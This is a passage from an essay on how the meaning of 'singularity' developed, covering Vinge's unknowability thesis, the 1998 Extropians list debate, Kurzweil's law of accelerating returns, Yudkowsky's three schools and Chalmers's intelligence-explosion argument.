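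The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that people make predictions whenever they have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. The strong claim would require that no such evidence could bear on life after the singularity.

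Nielsen argued that we already have some evidence about what lies beyond the horizon, because even a superhuman mind has to obey the laws of physics. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think nobody will ever do it. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy unknown quantum states. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so there may be further limits that nobody has derived yet.

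He found other limits in the theory of computation. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, the task is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently, and even modest cases can require impractical amounts of time and space. A greater mind might find a clever approach to particular cases, but it could not find an efficient general method for such a machine.

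Vinge had once suggested, possibly through one of his characters, that after the singularity people might attain any goal that a human could state and objectively measure. He now accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach. The future after the singularity is therefore not "completely unknowable", but most of what people would want to know about it remains open, because relativity and the theory of computation are compatible with almost any form of society. Nielsen conceded that these constraints were perhaps not the interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions.

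Finney replaced the goldfish with insects. He argued that an insect probably does not understand anything, so it makes little sense to say that it fails to understand human beings. But its instincts contain a working model of its surroundings. A butterfly treats people as large animals and avoids them, which is often right. Lice, ants and cockroaches do well around people. These creatures predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them, in as much detail as their models allow, and people might be able to do the same with posthumans.

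However, the insects got their models from natural selection, over a very large number of generations in which individuals with the wrong instincts died. People meeting superhuman minds for the first time would have had no such preparation. A cockroach's instincts also don't warn it about a new insecticide. Finney's example does show that a creature can predict something about minds far beyond its own, but how useful its predictions are depends on whether those minds keep doing familiar things.

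### Vinge's own picture of the far side

Vinge enclosed with his replies a short essay he had written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996. He offered it as one "possible flavor of unknowability" and added "sic" and a smiling face to acknowledge the contradiction.

Vinge wrote in the essay that the post-human era was in a sense beyond human knowing, because its major players would be "as gods compared to us". People who tried to imagine it usually thought of how humans treat animals, and were frightened. He suggested two other models, bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria pass genetic material across a huge range of types, so even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. Corporations compete, merge and break up, but few of the people in them die as a result, and what the losers have learned can survive.

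He then imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Nodes would join to work on a very hard problem and later separate into "smaller souls", some perhaps only human in size, for jobs that required moving about. Competition would be closer to sharing than to a fight for survival. Vinge still found this world frightening, because it undermined the idea of a self that persists.

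This is quite a detailed picture of a future that Vinge placed behind an opaque wall. He got the details by enlarging arrangements that people already understand. He did not try to say what the great minds would think, which was the difficulty he had raised in his argument about writers. The picture could also be entirely wrong, and he presented it as one scenario among several.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

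Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, at first agreed that we can't see past the singularity. He asked what life would be like after it and answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He later developed a more precise position, which he called Vingean uncertainty and explained with chess.

If you could predict every move of a player much stronger than you, you could play those moves in your own games and would be at least as strong. Since you are weaker, you can't predict every move, but you can still be confident that the stronger player will beat an opponent who is no better than you.

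Chess ratings give a numerical example of this. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91. The formula doesn't include openings or tactics, and someone who had never learned the rules could use it.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes a similar point using the example of a nuclear bomb whose trigger depends on radioactive decay. Anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen.

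Yudkowsky keeps the part of Vinge's reasoning about writers. An author can truthfully report that a superhuman character won and still be unable to describe how. Yudkowsky also shows why this does not make the future completely unknowable, since we can know a mind's results without knowing its methods.

However, the prediction is easier in chess than it would be elsewhere, because everybody knows what a chess player is trying to achieve and the rules define exactly when the game is over. If we don't know what a superhuman mind wants, predicting that it will get it tells us very little about the world. Bostrom tried to supply the missing goal with his track hypothesis, though he admitted its difficulties. Chess ratings also summarise a long record of games, and the first superhuman mind would have no record against any opponent.

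### Does the horizon define the singularity?

A horizon also depends on the observer. Hans Moravec disliked the word in 1982 because he expected to take part in the change himself. Vinge recalled to Orban that Moravec said he intended "to ride that curve" and would find what was going on quite clear. Vinge granted in 2008 that his claims about unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

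He was less sure that the traveller would still be the same person on arrival. In the conversation with Kelly, he compared a self to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which turns a bathtub of water blue and is still faintly visible in a swimming pool. After enough growth, the self would be like the same dye poured into the Atlantic, too diluted to see. On that view, Moravec's clear-sighted traveller might exist but have little in common with Moravec.

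Vinge's concession in 2008 helps to answer Bostrom's question about definitions. If people enhanced their minds enough to follow events, they would face no wall, but there would still be minds greater than any in the human past, and Vinge would still have called their creation the singularity. He told Orban in the same interview that the "fundamental crux" was making or becoming things smarter than humans.

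The best evidence on the other side is Vinge's remark to Kelly that unknowability was the reason for calling the event a singularity. But a reason for choosing a name need not be part of what the name means. In that answer he first described the event as the arrival of machines smarter than any human, and mentioned unknowability only to explain the name. He used the same order in his two-point summary of 1998, saying first that superhuman intelligence is plausible within a few years, and then that its existence "would yield" progress that is less understandable.

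The horizon is therefore an effect Vinge expected the singularity to have. If superhuman minds arrived and ordinary people understood the results fairly well, his singularity would still have happened, but he would have been wrong about this effect. He seems to have seen it this way too, since in his reply to Hanson he called the unknowability of superhumans a claim and then, in brackets, a conjecture.

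## Had the singularity already happened? The argument of September 1998

Hanson's open debate on the Extropians list ran from 6 to 20 September 1998. He had invited 34 people to comment beforehand, and thirteen did. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Gunther Stent and Gregory Stock were among those who did not.

Much of the debate was about how soon superhuman minds might arrive and what they would do, but several people doubted that the singularity was still to come. On 16 September, Vinge wrote that great change brings to mind "all sorts of things that might be called a singularity", and that discussions of his work had usually spread to "things quite different" from what he had written about.

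### Firms as superhuman minds

Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen, made the fullest case that the singularity had already happened. Vinge's essay on the post-human world had used business corporations as a model of how superhuman minds might merge and divide. In *Singularity: been there, done that* (1998), Sullivan replied that if superhuman minds would resemble corporations, then corporations might already be doing much of what people expected from superhuman minds.

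Sullivan started with Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, set in a galaxy where the physics of each region limits how complex its organisations can become. Civilisations in a favoured region called the High Beyond sell devices that their neighbours lower down cannot make, even when the neighbours understand them. Individuals there are much like those elsewhere, but they are better organised. Sullivan then rewrote this description with Western countries in place of the High Beyond. He replaced the special physics with mass literacy, reliable contracts, secure property and a working price system, because these let people cooperate for long periods on projects that none of them could grasp alone.

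Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Thirty years earlier, a huge number of people and companies had worked together to reach the Moon, then moved on to other work when they could not sustain the effort. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind, but bases decisions on far more thinking than one person could do. Sullivan concluded that, judged by what superhuman beings would achieve, "the Singularity happened already", or people were living through it. He credited this to language, money, writing and law.

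He also predicted that if people could link their brains directly, "everything and not very much" would change. Individuals might have to redefine what it means to be human. Above the level of the individual, training would cost less and it would be easier to find the right thinker for a job, but the process would be the same type that Western economies already use. He didn't expect linked brains to avoid stupid mistakes, since single brains make slips and contradict themselves.

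Hal Finney replied about an hour later and applied the point to the Y2K bug, which people feared would make older software fail in 2000 because it stored only the last two digits of a year. The most extreme pessimists argued that the problem was too complex for anyone to understand, and therefore impossible for humans to fix. Finney answered that this did not follow, because people collectively already have "superhuman" capabilities. He allowed that the bug might still prove catastrophic, but it did not.

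The next day Hanson also said that Sullivan's way of thinking about the matter was the right one, and he put it in economic terms. In a market, a smarter creature is one whose labour earns higher pay. Vinge's singularity then becomes a claim that the economy will grow very fast, because money spent on improving computers will quickly return twice the capital invested. In this version nothing special happens when a machine passes the best human mind. Hanson asked for an analysis that would identify what was going to change and show why it would make growth so much faster than in recent experience. He did not say that the singularity had already occurred.

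Sullivan was right that firms achieve things no individual could achieve or fully follow. But a 747 is too much for one person because it has so many parts. An engineer who doesn't understand the engines could study them, and somebody else already understands them. Vinge's goldfish could not learn any part of what it doesn't understand. To be superhuman in Vinge's strong sense, a firm would need to produce ideas that none of its members could understand even with time and teaching, and Sullivan gave no example of such an idea. His case is stronger if Vinge's weak superhumanity, which needs only speed, is enough, because a large staff can also do a lot of human-level thinking quickly.

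Sullivan's list of causes also doesn't fit well with counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions as singularities. Language is far older than farming, and money and writing are thousands of years older than the steam engine. He described a slow accumulation of ways to cooperate, with no obvious date, and gave neither revolution a special place in it.

### A limit that moves with the observer

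Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, no longer believed in a single point after which development would break or speed up without limit. He thought the singularity had "already arrived" for most people, because nobody had a good model of where civilisation was going and most people had never tried to make one. The future would confuse them about as much as the present did. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, allows many points of entry and has an "ever-elusive position".

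Chislenko also suspected that forecasters mistake the latest trend for the climax of history. They had watched population until its growth slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. Next they watched expansion into space, but they turned to computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge accepted that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, but he thought hardware still deserved special attention because powerful computers were plausibly connected with creating superhuman intelligence.

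Hanson eventually gave up trying to keep everyone on Vinge's concept. In one of 15 selected posts from the discussion, he wrote "O.K. Uncle" and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Just after this, on 16 September, Michael Lorrey took the idea of an observer's horizon further. In *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, Lorrey (1998) defined the singularity as the limit of what an observer can imagine. He argued that as observers become more intelligent they can see further, so the limit retreats and the singularity "will NEVER be reached".

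Lorrey drew a chart on which observers always place themselves at "human", with "savage" below and "superhuman" above. An observer therefore never reaches their own singularity, though other people could already be past it. He thought the list's own "internet civilization" was already superhumanly incomprehensible to some people then alive. Damien Broderick joked in reply that this must be why such people used worshipful terms like "geek" and "nerd".

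Emmanuel Charpentier agreed with Lorrey, and suggested that every field of knowledge might have a continuous series of horizons that everybody is constantly walking towards. Joe Dees replied by listing revolutions from the twentieth century alone, including nuclear power, plastics, transistors, television, computers, genetics and lasers. The changes still ahead seemed to him mainly different in degree, and he asked whether "we have been in the singularity for a while now", with only refinements to come. This contradicted Lorrey's view that the singularity always lies ahead.

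By Lorrey's definition, the agricultural and industrial revolutions took people past the singularity as earlier people would have seen it, but those who lived through the changes never reached one of their own. The definition also blurs a distinction Sullivan had drawn on the same list in July, between being unable to predict the future and being unable to imagine its possibilities at all, which was Vinge's worry. Sullivan wrote that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998, but pointed out that Benjamin Franklin had thought of cryonics, the preservation of people for later revival, in the eighteenth century. By Vinge's stricter standard, the nineteenth century is a poor candidate for a singularity, since people can imagine many things that they cannot forecast.

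A contributor signing as den Otter replied to Lorrey within the hour. He argued that if the singularity is the emergence of superintelligence, or begins with it, it will be "a real event at a certain (fixed) point in time", perhaps thirty years away. He thought this definition more useful. He also rejected the comparison with people who lack modern technology, because they belong to the same species as people who have it and share the same basic traits, whereas superintelligences would be like "a completely alien life form".

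Such an event might be hard to date if machines improved gradually. Historians disagree by decades about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they don't conclude that the answer depends on who is looking. Lorrey could still say that people who grew more intelligent along the way would never notice a special day. He might be right, but that would not refute den Otter, because an event can happen without anyone noticing it at the time. The limit Lorrey described on what observers can imagine could exist alongside the possible event den Otter described.

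### Yudkowsky's two singularities

Two days before that exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a way to settle the argument. He was answering both Sullivan and Doug Bailey. On 14 September, Bailey had asked whether present-day people were superintelligences. In *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, Bailey (1998) imagined a Roman philosopher testing members of the list, who could multiply 90-digit numbers with their laptops. The philosopher might well decide that they met the definition of a superintelligence, and hunter-gatherers of 20,000 BCE would take them for gods. Bailey called this "virtual SI" and admitted that the idea was empirically weak.

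In *Singularity: Horizon*, Yudkowsky (1998) distinguished two meanings of the word "singularity", which he called Singularity::Horizon and Singularity::Transcendence. The double colon comes from C++, where it shows which group a name belongs to. To explain the first meaning, he divided human history into five "Speed Phases", each with its own doubling time.

| Speed Phase | Doubling time, in Yudkowsky's terms |
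|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | eons |
| Agricultural | millennia |
| Printing-press | centuries |
| Industrial | a few decades |
| Collaborative filtering | a few years or months |

An advance from one phase to the next is a Singularity::Horizon. Yudkowsky placed the world of 1998 in the industrial phase, so three such advances had already happened, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

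The fourth would come with collaborative filtering, in which software recommends things to a person based on what people with similar tastes have liked. Yudkowsky imagined an Internet where anyone could instantly find whatever they would most want to read. He thought this would make the world as incomprehensible to people of 1998 as the world of 1998 would be to Newton, though less so than that world would be to Socrates.

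Yudkowsky defined Singularity::Transcendence, which he also called "Transcension" in the same message, as "the total remaking of the world by superintelligences". This had not happened. People who asked themselves whether they were already in the Horizon would usually say yes if they were thinking of the past and no if they were thinking of the future. Yudkowsky considered the choice between Horizon and Transcendence as the "real" singularity a matter of semantics.

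He put corporations "squarely in the Horizon". He thought they had some non-human capabilities, and that their quality might even determine a society's Speed Phase, but he wanted to keep "superintelligence" for something much greater than human. Seen from the present, he thought the most fundamental difference was speed. He wrote that even a superintelligence no smarter than an ordinary corporation could fit a year of technological progress into a few hours if it ran a thousand times faster.

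The arithmetic gives about nine hours. Yudkowsky also wrote that the next ten thousand years of change could take place in hours, which would need a much larger speedup. At a thousand times the normal rate, that change would take ten years. Fitting it into ten hours would require a rate almost nine million times normal. Max More had objected in his own commentary that very fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. If so, progress would speed up less than thought did.

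The proposal works fairly well as a way of labelling events, because it lets people call farming and industry singularities without implying that they resembled the arrival of a superhuman mind. But Yudkowsky did not say what was doubling. If he meant economic output, the technology of his fifth phase has spread but the phase's growth rate has not followed. Recommendation software is now everywhere, and the world economy still takes decades to double. He could answer that the software still falls well short of what he described.

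His use of speed also blurs the boundary between the two kinds. The doubling times in his list shrink from eons to months, and if a further step cut them to days or hours, Transcendence would look like a sixth Speed Phase. Superhuman minds would still set it apart, but that is Vinge's condition, and Yudkowsky did not draw the line exactly where Vinge did. He placed a world of "neurohackers", who would presumably alter their own brains, in the fifth phase. Vinge had listed improvements to the human intellect among the routes to the singularity, so neurohackers who became superhuman would bring about Vinge's singularity but still belong to Yudkowsky's Horizon.

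"Horizon" also had an older meaning. In the commentary Yudkowsky had written for Hanson, it was the first stage of the future singularity, which would start with the first transhuman and might last a generation. As late as 12 September, he called enhancing human intelligence a "Slow Horizon" in a message. Two days later the same label covered the switch from hunting to farming, which involved no transhuman.

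Sullivan and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what would happen, and new labels could not settle that. Sullivan expected little to change above the level of the individual, while Yudkowsky expected nothing of the present world to remain.

On 18 September, Yudkowsky posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, the singularity reveals itself to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a cognitive engineer, and each describes it in terms of his own field. The last verse is "And they are still debating". Yudkowsky's two-part terminology did not end the confusion. Seven years later, Sullivan (2005) wrote in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* that "the Singularity" had become "slippery, with many possible (if related) meanings".

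### Vinge's case against "horizon"

In his reply to Anders Sandberg, Vinge had agreed that people could reasonably use "singularity" in several ways connected with technical progress, but said that he used it only for one form of progress and its consequences. On 19 September, Hanson forwarded another message from Vinge. In it, Vinge conceded that a person who became greater than human would "regard the singularity more properly as a horizon", but gave two main reasons for preferring the word "singularity".

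Vinge thought the change brought by the singularity would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human being. The word "horizon" sounded to him like past technological horizons, which "the innate flexibility of the human mind" could accommodate.

A message Nick Bostrom sent five days earlier, in reply to Bailey's question about the Roman philosopher, helps to test this. Bostrom used psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, which depends on a person's knowledge and concepts, and fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power. He argued that a gifted child from Roman times, brought up in the modern world, could do whatever modern people do, because the Romans had about as much fluid intelligence as people today and lacked only the crystallised kind. Superintelligences would be ahead in both, so no amount of schooling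 would make a present-day human their equal.

The same argument applies to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Even if an adult hunter-gatherer never got used to an industrial city, a child who grew up there could have. The switch to farming was also slow enough that most people were born into the way of life their parents had already reached. Vinge was right about the past, since people did adapt to both changes, largely because children grew up with them.

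His claim about the future is less secure because it rests on a forecast. If people with good teachers could understand a superhuman world, their flexibility would let them adapt to that change too, and this objection to "horizon" would fail. Bostrom himself thought that humans could in principle carry out a superintelligence's computations step by step, given enough time. He called superintelligences qualitatively superior because he thought that was probably the "least misleading" description in practice.

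Sullivan raised another difficulty on 25 September, after the official debate had ended, in the thread *Professional intuitions*. He argued that people should judge the suddenness of a new level from the level just below it. "No fair judging the Industrial Revolution by dogs or rocks", he wrote. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution should be judged by people from the society before it, and the singularity by people who already live with books and corporations. He did not think even the rise of *Homo sapiens* was very sudden for other large mammals, since animals in Africa and Eurasia had coped, at least until humans moved up another level or two.

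This is a reasonable rule for judging speed, but Vinge's first reason is about the size of the eventual difference. Chimpanzees still cannot understand a city, even though they have had a very long time to get used to humans.

Vinge also objected that "horizon" assumes "persistence of identity", since it implies a traveller who is still the same after crossing it. He compared the singularity to the change from a fertilised egg, or an embryo of four cells, to a human child. He thought this change was too large for the image of a horizon, even though the child encompasses the embryo and could be called an enhanced version of it. He admitted that "horizon" had the advantage of implying that change continues.

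The analogy works against Lorrey's argument. An embryo becomes a child by small steps, with no moment when one suddenly replaces the other. Likewise, each observer in a long series could consider themselves human and fully understand the next, even if the last had almost nothing in common with the first. The first might be unable to understand the last even though no one in the series ever met a wall.

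Vinge's embryo comparison is less convincing as an argument that identity would be lost. An embryo of four cells has no memories, plans or point of view, so it has no self to lose by becoming a child. Adults who enhanced their minds would start with all of these and might keep them. If they did, growing from a child into an adult would be a closer comparison, and most adults would readily say they were that child. By choosing an embryo, Vinge already assumes that the change will be enormous, so his second reason depends partly on the same forecast as his first.

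His second analogy depends less on size. In the distributed computer systems that engineers were then designing, processes were changeable and short-lived. Vinge imagined scaling such systems up until some of the processes were at least as powerful as a human mind, and he found it hard to see this as "'us' just moving along to better things". If a mind divides into two for separate jobs, and one half later merges with a third mind, there may be no good way to say which one is the original traveller.

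Sullivan's firms also divide and merge, and a company that has been through several mergers may have no clear identity. Its employees still keep their own identities, as did the farmers who moved into factories. Vinge's second reason therefore does separate past revolutions from a future in which minds themselves divide and merge. It does not apply to his first route to the singularity, in which a computer becomes conscious and people stay as they are.

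## How did Kurzweil and Yudkowsky change the meaning?

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a much larger public and defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition mentions neither a superhuman mind nor a limit on what people can foresee. Kurzweil did expect superhuman minds, and thought that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided brain. But he made them part of his forecast, whereas Vinge had made them part of the definition and treated the speed of change as a side effect.

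Read literally, Kurzweil's definition comes close to covering the Industrial Revolution, which also transformed human life irreversibly. The word "future" excludes it, but Kurzweil sets no minimum speed of change that would exclude it too. He also cited Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and read it as saying that progress is exponential, though Ulam had written only that it was accelerating. Vinge had set that sentence aside because he thought it described normal progress, so Kurzweil was bringing back an older meaning.

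Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), moved back towards Vinge's meaning. Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to connect people's brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving them millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. He calls this merger with AI the singularity, and still expects it around 2045. It resembles one of Vinge's four routes, in which the link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman. Neither farming nor industry qualifies under this definition, because neither extended the brain itself.

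### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Its main steps are these:

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods that one stage produced to create the next stage, so its rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. As a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows.
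3. Each particular method, or paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential, and a new paradigm then allows growth to continue.
4. Biological evolution is a process of this kind, and technology is its continuation.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers by the speed that $1,000 would buy, and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Over that time engineers had moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so the growth had continued through four changes of paradigm.

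His later figures fit the third step better than the second. In the 2024 book, he calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is a little over 13 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have multiplied the amount of computing per dollar by about 262,000. Growth was still exponential, but the doubling time had stopped shrinking.

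Kurzweil estimates how often people replace one fundamental approach with another across technology as a whole, and he thinks this rate doubles every ten years. He concludes that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end gives roughly that total, while a smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800 years. Progress in 2045 would be about 23 times as fast as in 2000, but the curve has no feature that distinguishes 2045 from 2035 or 2055.

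Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", the point where exponential growth stops looking flat and turns explosive. But where the knee appears depends on the chart's scale. If something doubles every year, a ten-year chart seems to bend upwards around year seven, while a twenty-year chart looks flat until about year seventeen.

Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, criticised Kurzweil on these grounds. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that the effects still differ greatly at different points. When an early computer network grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same eightfold growth, from 10 million to 80 million, mattered far more. This is a reasonable reply, but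 it means that dating his singularity requires a judgement about effects, which the curve cannot supply.

### Farming and industry as points on a line

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, mostly according to what holds its information.

| Epoch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms hold information in their structure |
| 2. Biology | DNA holds information |
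| 3. Brains | Nervous systems hold information in neural patterns |
| 4. Technology | People hold information in the designs of their tools and machines |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | The singularity begins |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Intelligence spreads through matter and energy beyond Earth |

Farming and industry both belong to the fourth epoch, which began with simple tools, so neither of them starts an epoch of its own.

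He also places them on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The events run from the origin of life through agriculture, writing, city-states, printing and the Industrial Revolution to the personal computer. They lie close to a straight line, and neither agriculture nor the Industrial Revolution marks a break in it. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

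The line may partly result from the way people remember history. The first gap covers about half the time from the origin of life to the present, and the last covers about half the time from the personal computer to 2005. Anyone who lists more events from recent centuries than from the distant past will tend to get gaps that shrink like this. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, warned that people have more data for recent times and that events close to them may seem more dramatic.

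Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen his events to fit by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He found the same acceleration, which makes it unlikely that his own choices produced the line. But modern authors compiled all the lists, so the lists could share a bias towards recent events. The physicist Theodore Modis, who grouped the events into 28 milestones, drew a different conclusion. According to Sandberg, Modis found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up.

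Kurzweil did not intend the line as a forecast. When the writer Kevin Drum extended it, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the chart showed only that change had accelerated. If every gap between events is half of the time left before the present, infinitely many events must fall just before the date the chart is drawn, whatever that date is.

### Forecasts from beyond the horizon

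Kurzweil also used the event horizon as a metaphor, writing in his reply to Kelly that "singularity" referred to the horizon around a black hole and not to infinity. In 2024 he traced the word to the infinitely dense point at a black hole's centre, but said he used it because people cannot comprehend such a radical change with their current intelligence.

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by the end of that decade, good software models of it by the mid-2020s, and machines with intelligence indistinguishable from a human's by the end of the 2020s. These events come before his singularity, but he also made a prediction for 2100, well after it. He thought it difficult, "although not impossible", to see past the singularity, and compared the task to working out from outside a black hole what happens inside it.

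The editor John W. Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write the story of a superhuman mind. Kurzweil made a small attempt in his 2005 book, which includes dialogues with George, a machine from 2048. George offers to take care of a woman's résumé and promises to be devoted to her. He sounds like a courteous human assistant, as one would expect if Campbell was right.

Kurzweil also treats the horizon as temporary, because he expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens. Moravec had expressed a similar idea in 1982, when he told Vinge that he intended to ride the curve.

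### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky was tired of people mixing these ideas into what he called "Singularity paste". In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he separated them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change: Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, including AI |
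| Event Horizon: Vinge | Human brains produced all past progress, and technology that improves on them will create a future different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind requires being as smart as it is, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion: Good, Yudkowsky | Minds smarter than human can use their intelligence to increase it further | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, so intelligence surges until it nears physical limits |

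The core claims support one another. Technology could accelerate until it produced a superhuman mind, which could then improve itself and make the world very strange.

The strong claims are harder to combine, above all those of the first two schools. Smooth curves can't show what computers will be able to do in 2099 if the future becomes absolutely unpredictable once superhuman minds arrive. The decisions of those minds might bend the curves. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past their arrival has therefore rejected Vinge's strong claim, even if the forecaster also talks about a horizon.

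The Intelligence Explosion view, held by Yudkowsky, and the Accelerating Change view, held by Kurzweil, differ on whether technological progress will break from its existing trend. Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up abruptly once thinking ran on transistors instead of neurons. Kurzweil also expected machines to redesign themselves, but he thought this would keep the trend going after unaided humans became too slow to sustain it.

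The two ideas are hard to reconcile in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He writes that scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. He also writes that machine intelligence in people's brains will at least double in power each year, as it had all along. If ordinary engineers need a year for one doubling, engineers who work a million times faster would need about thirty seconds, unless factories or experiments delayed them. This part of the dispute is about what will happen rather than what "singularity" means. A sharp fall in doubling times after machines took over most research would support Yudkowsky.

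His strong claim also supplies the premise missing from Good's argument. He compared improvements in intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each event causes more than one other on average. If each improvement leads to an average of 1.1 others, a single improvement leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth round, while at an average of 0.9 the total never exceeds ten. The comparison does not show which side of this threshold real machines would be on.

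Yudkowsky complained that other definitions lacked an argument. The old Extropian FAQ, for example, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition.

In 1998, he had called the agricultural and industrial revolutions "Horizons", each between one speed of growth and another. In the 2007 scheme, "Event Horizon" instead refers to minds greater than human, and the earlier revolutions matter only as part of the long acceleration described by the first school.

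### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

The Intelligence Explosion school's reading became the main one on LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky was a leading writer. The philosopher David Chalmers made the clearest argument for it in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He noted a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He took the core sense to be an explosion of intelligence through Good's mechanism, whether or not it reaches infinity, and used the word only for that.

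His argument needs three levels of intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

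Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, deliberate prevention and anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. He let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on dates like Kurzweil's. He also thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, which made hardware trends a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

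He offered two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and people have foresight, so they should be able to do it faster. Critics can reply that some mental processes are not mechanical, or that evolution needed enormous luck.

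The second premise depends on how people first create AI. If they use what Chalmers calls an extendible method, they can improve the method and get a more intelligent system. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate simulation needn't be more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The premise would fail if humans were at or near the limit of possible intelligence, which Chalmers thought implausible.

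The third premise is Good's argument in a more careful form. Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, it can then design a successor that improves on it by at least the same amount, and so can each later generation. To make sure the steps add up to a large increase, he suggests treating them as ratios. If every generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold.

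The argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which fails if the gains shrink with each generation, as they may in Good's version, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers clearly identified this assumption and presented it as plausible, but did not prove it.

It is also hard to say what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. After hearing Chalmers give the argument as a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, but only by comparison, which assumes some scale of intelligence.

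Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the concept of intelligence. His version requires an ability, such as programming, that helps its possessor build systems with more of that ability. It also requires that another ability, one people care about, rises along with the first. He thought this was more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

None of his premises refers to a historical growth curve or to what people can foresee, so whether the Industrial Revolution was sudden or gradual does not affect them. As with Good's argument, the past revolutions are not candidates for this kind of singularity.

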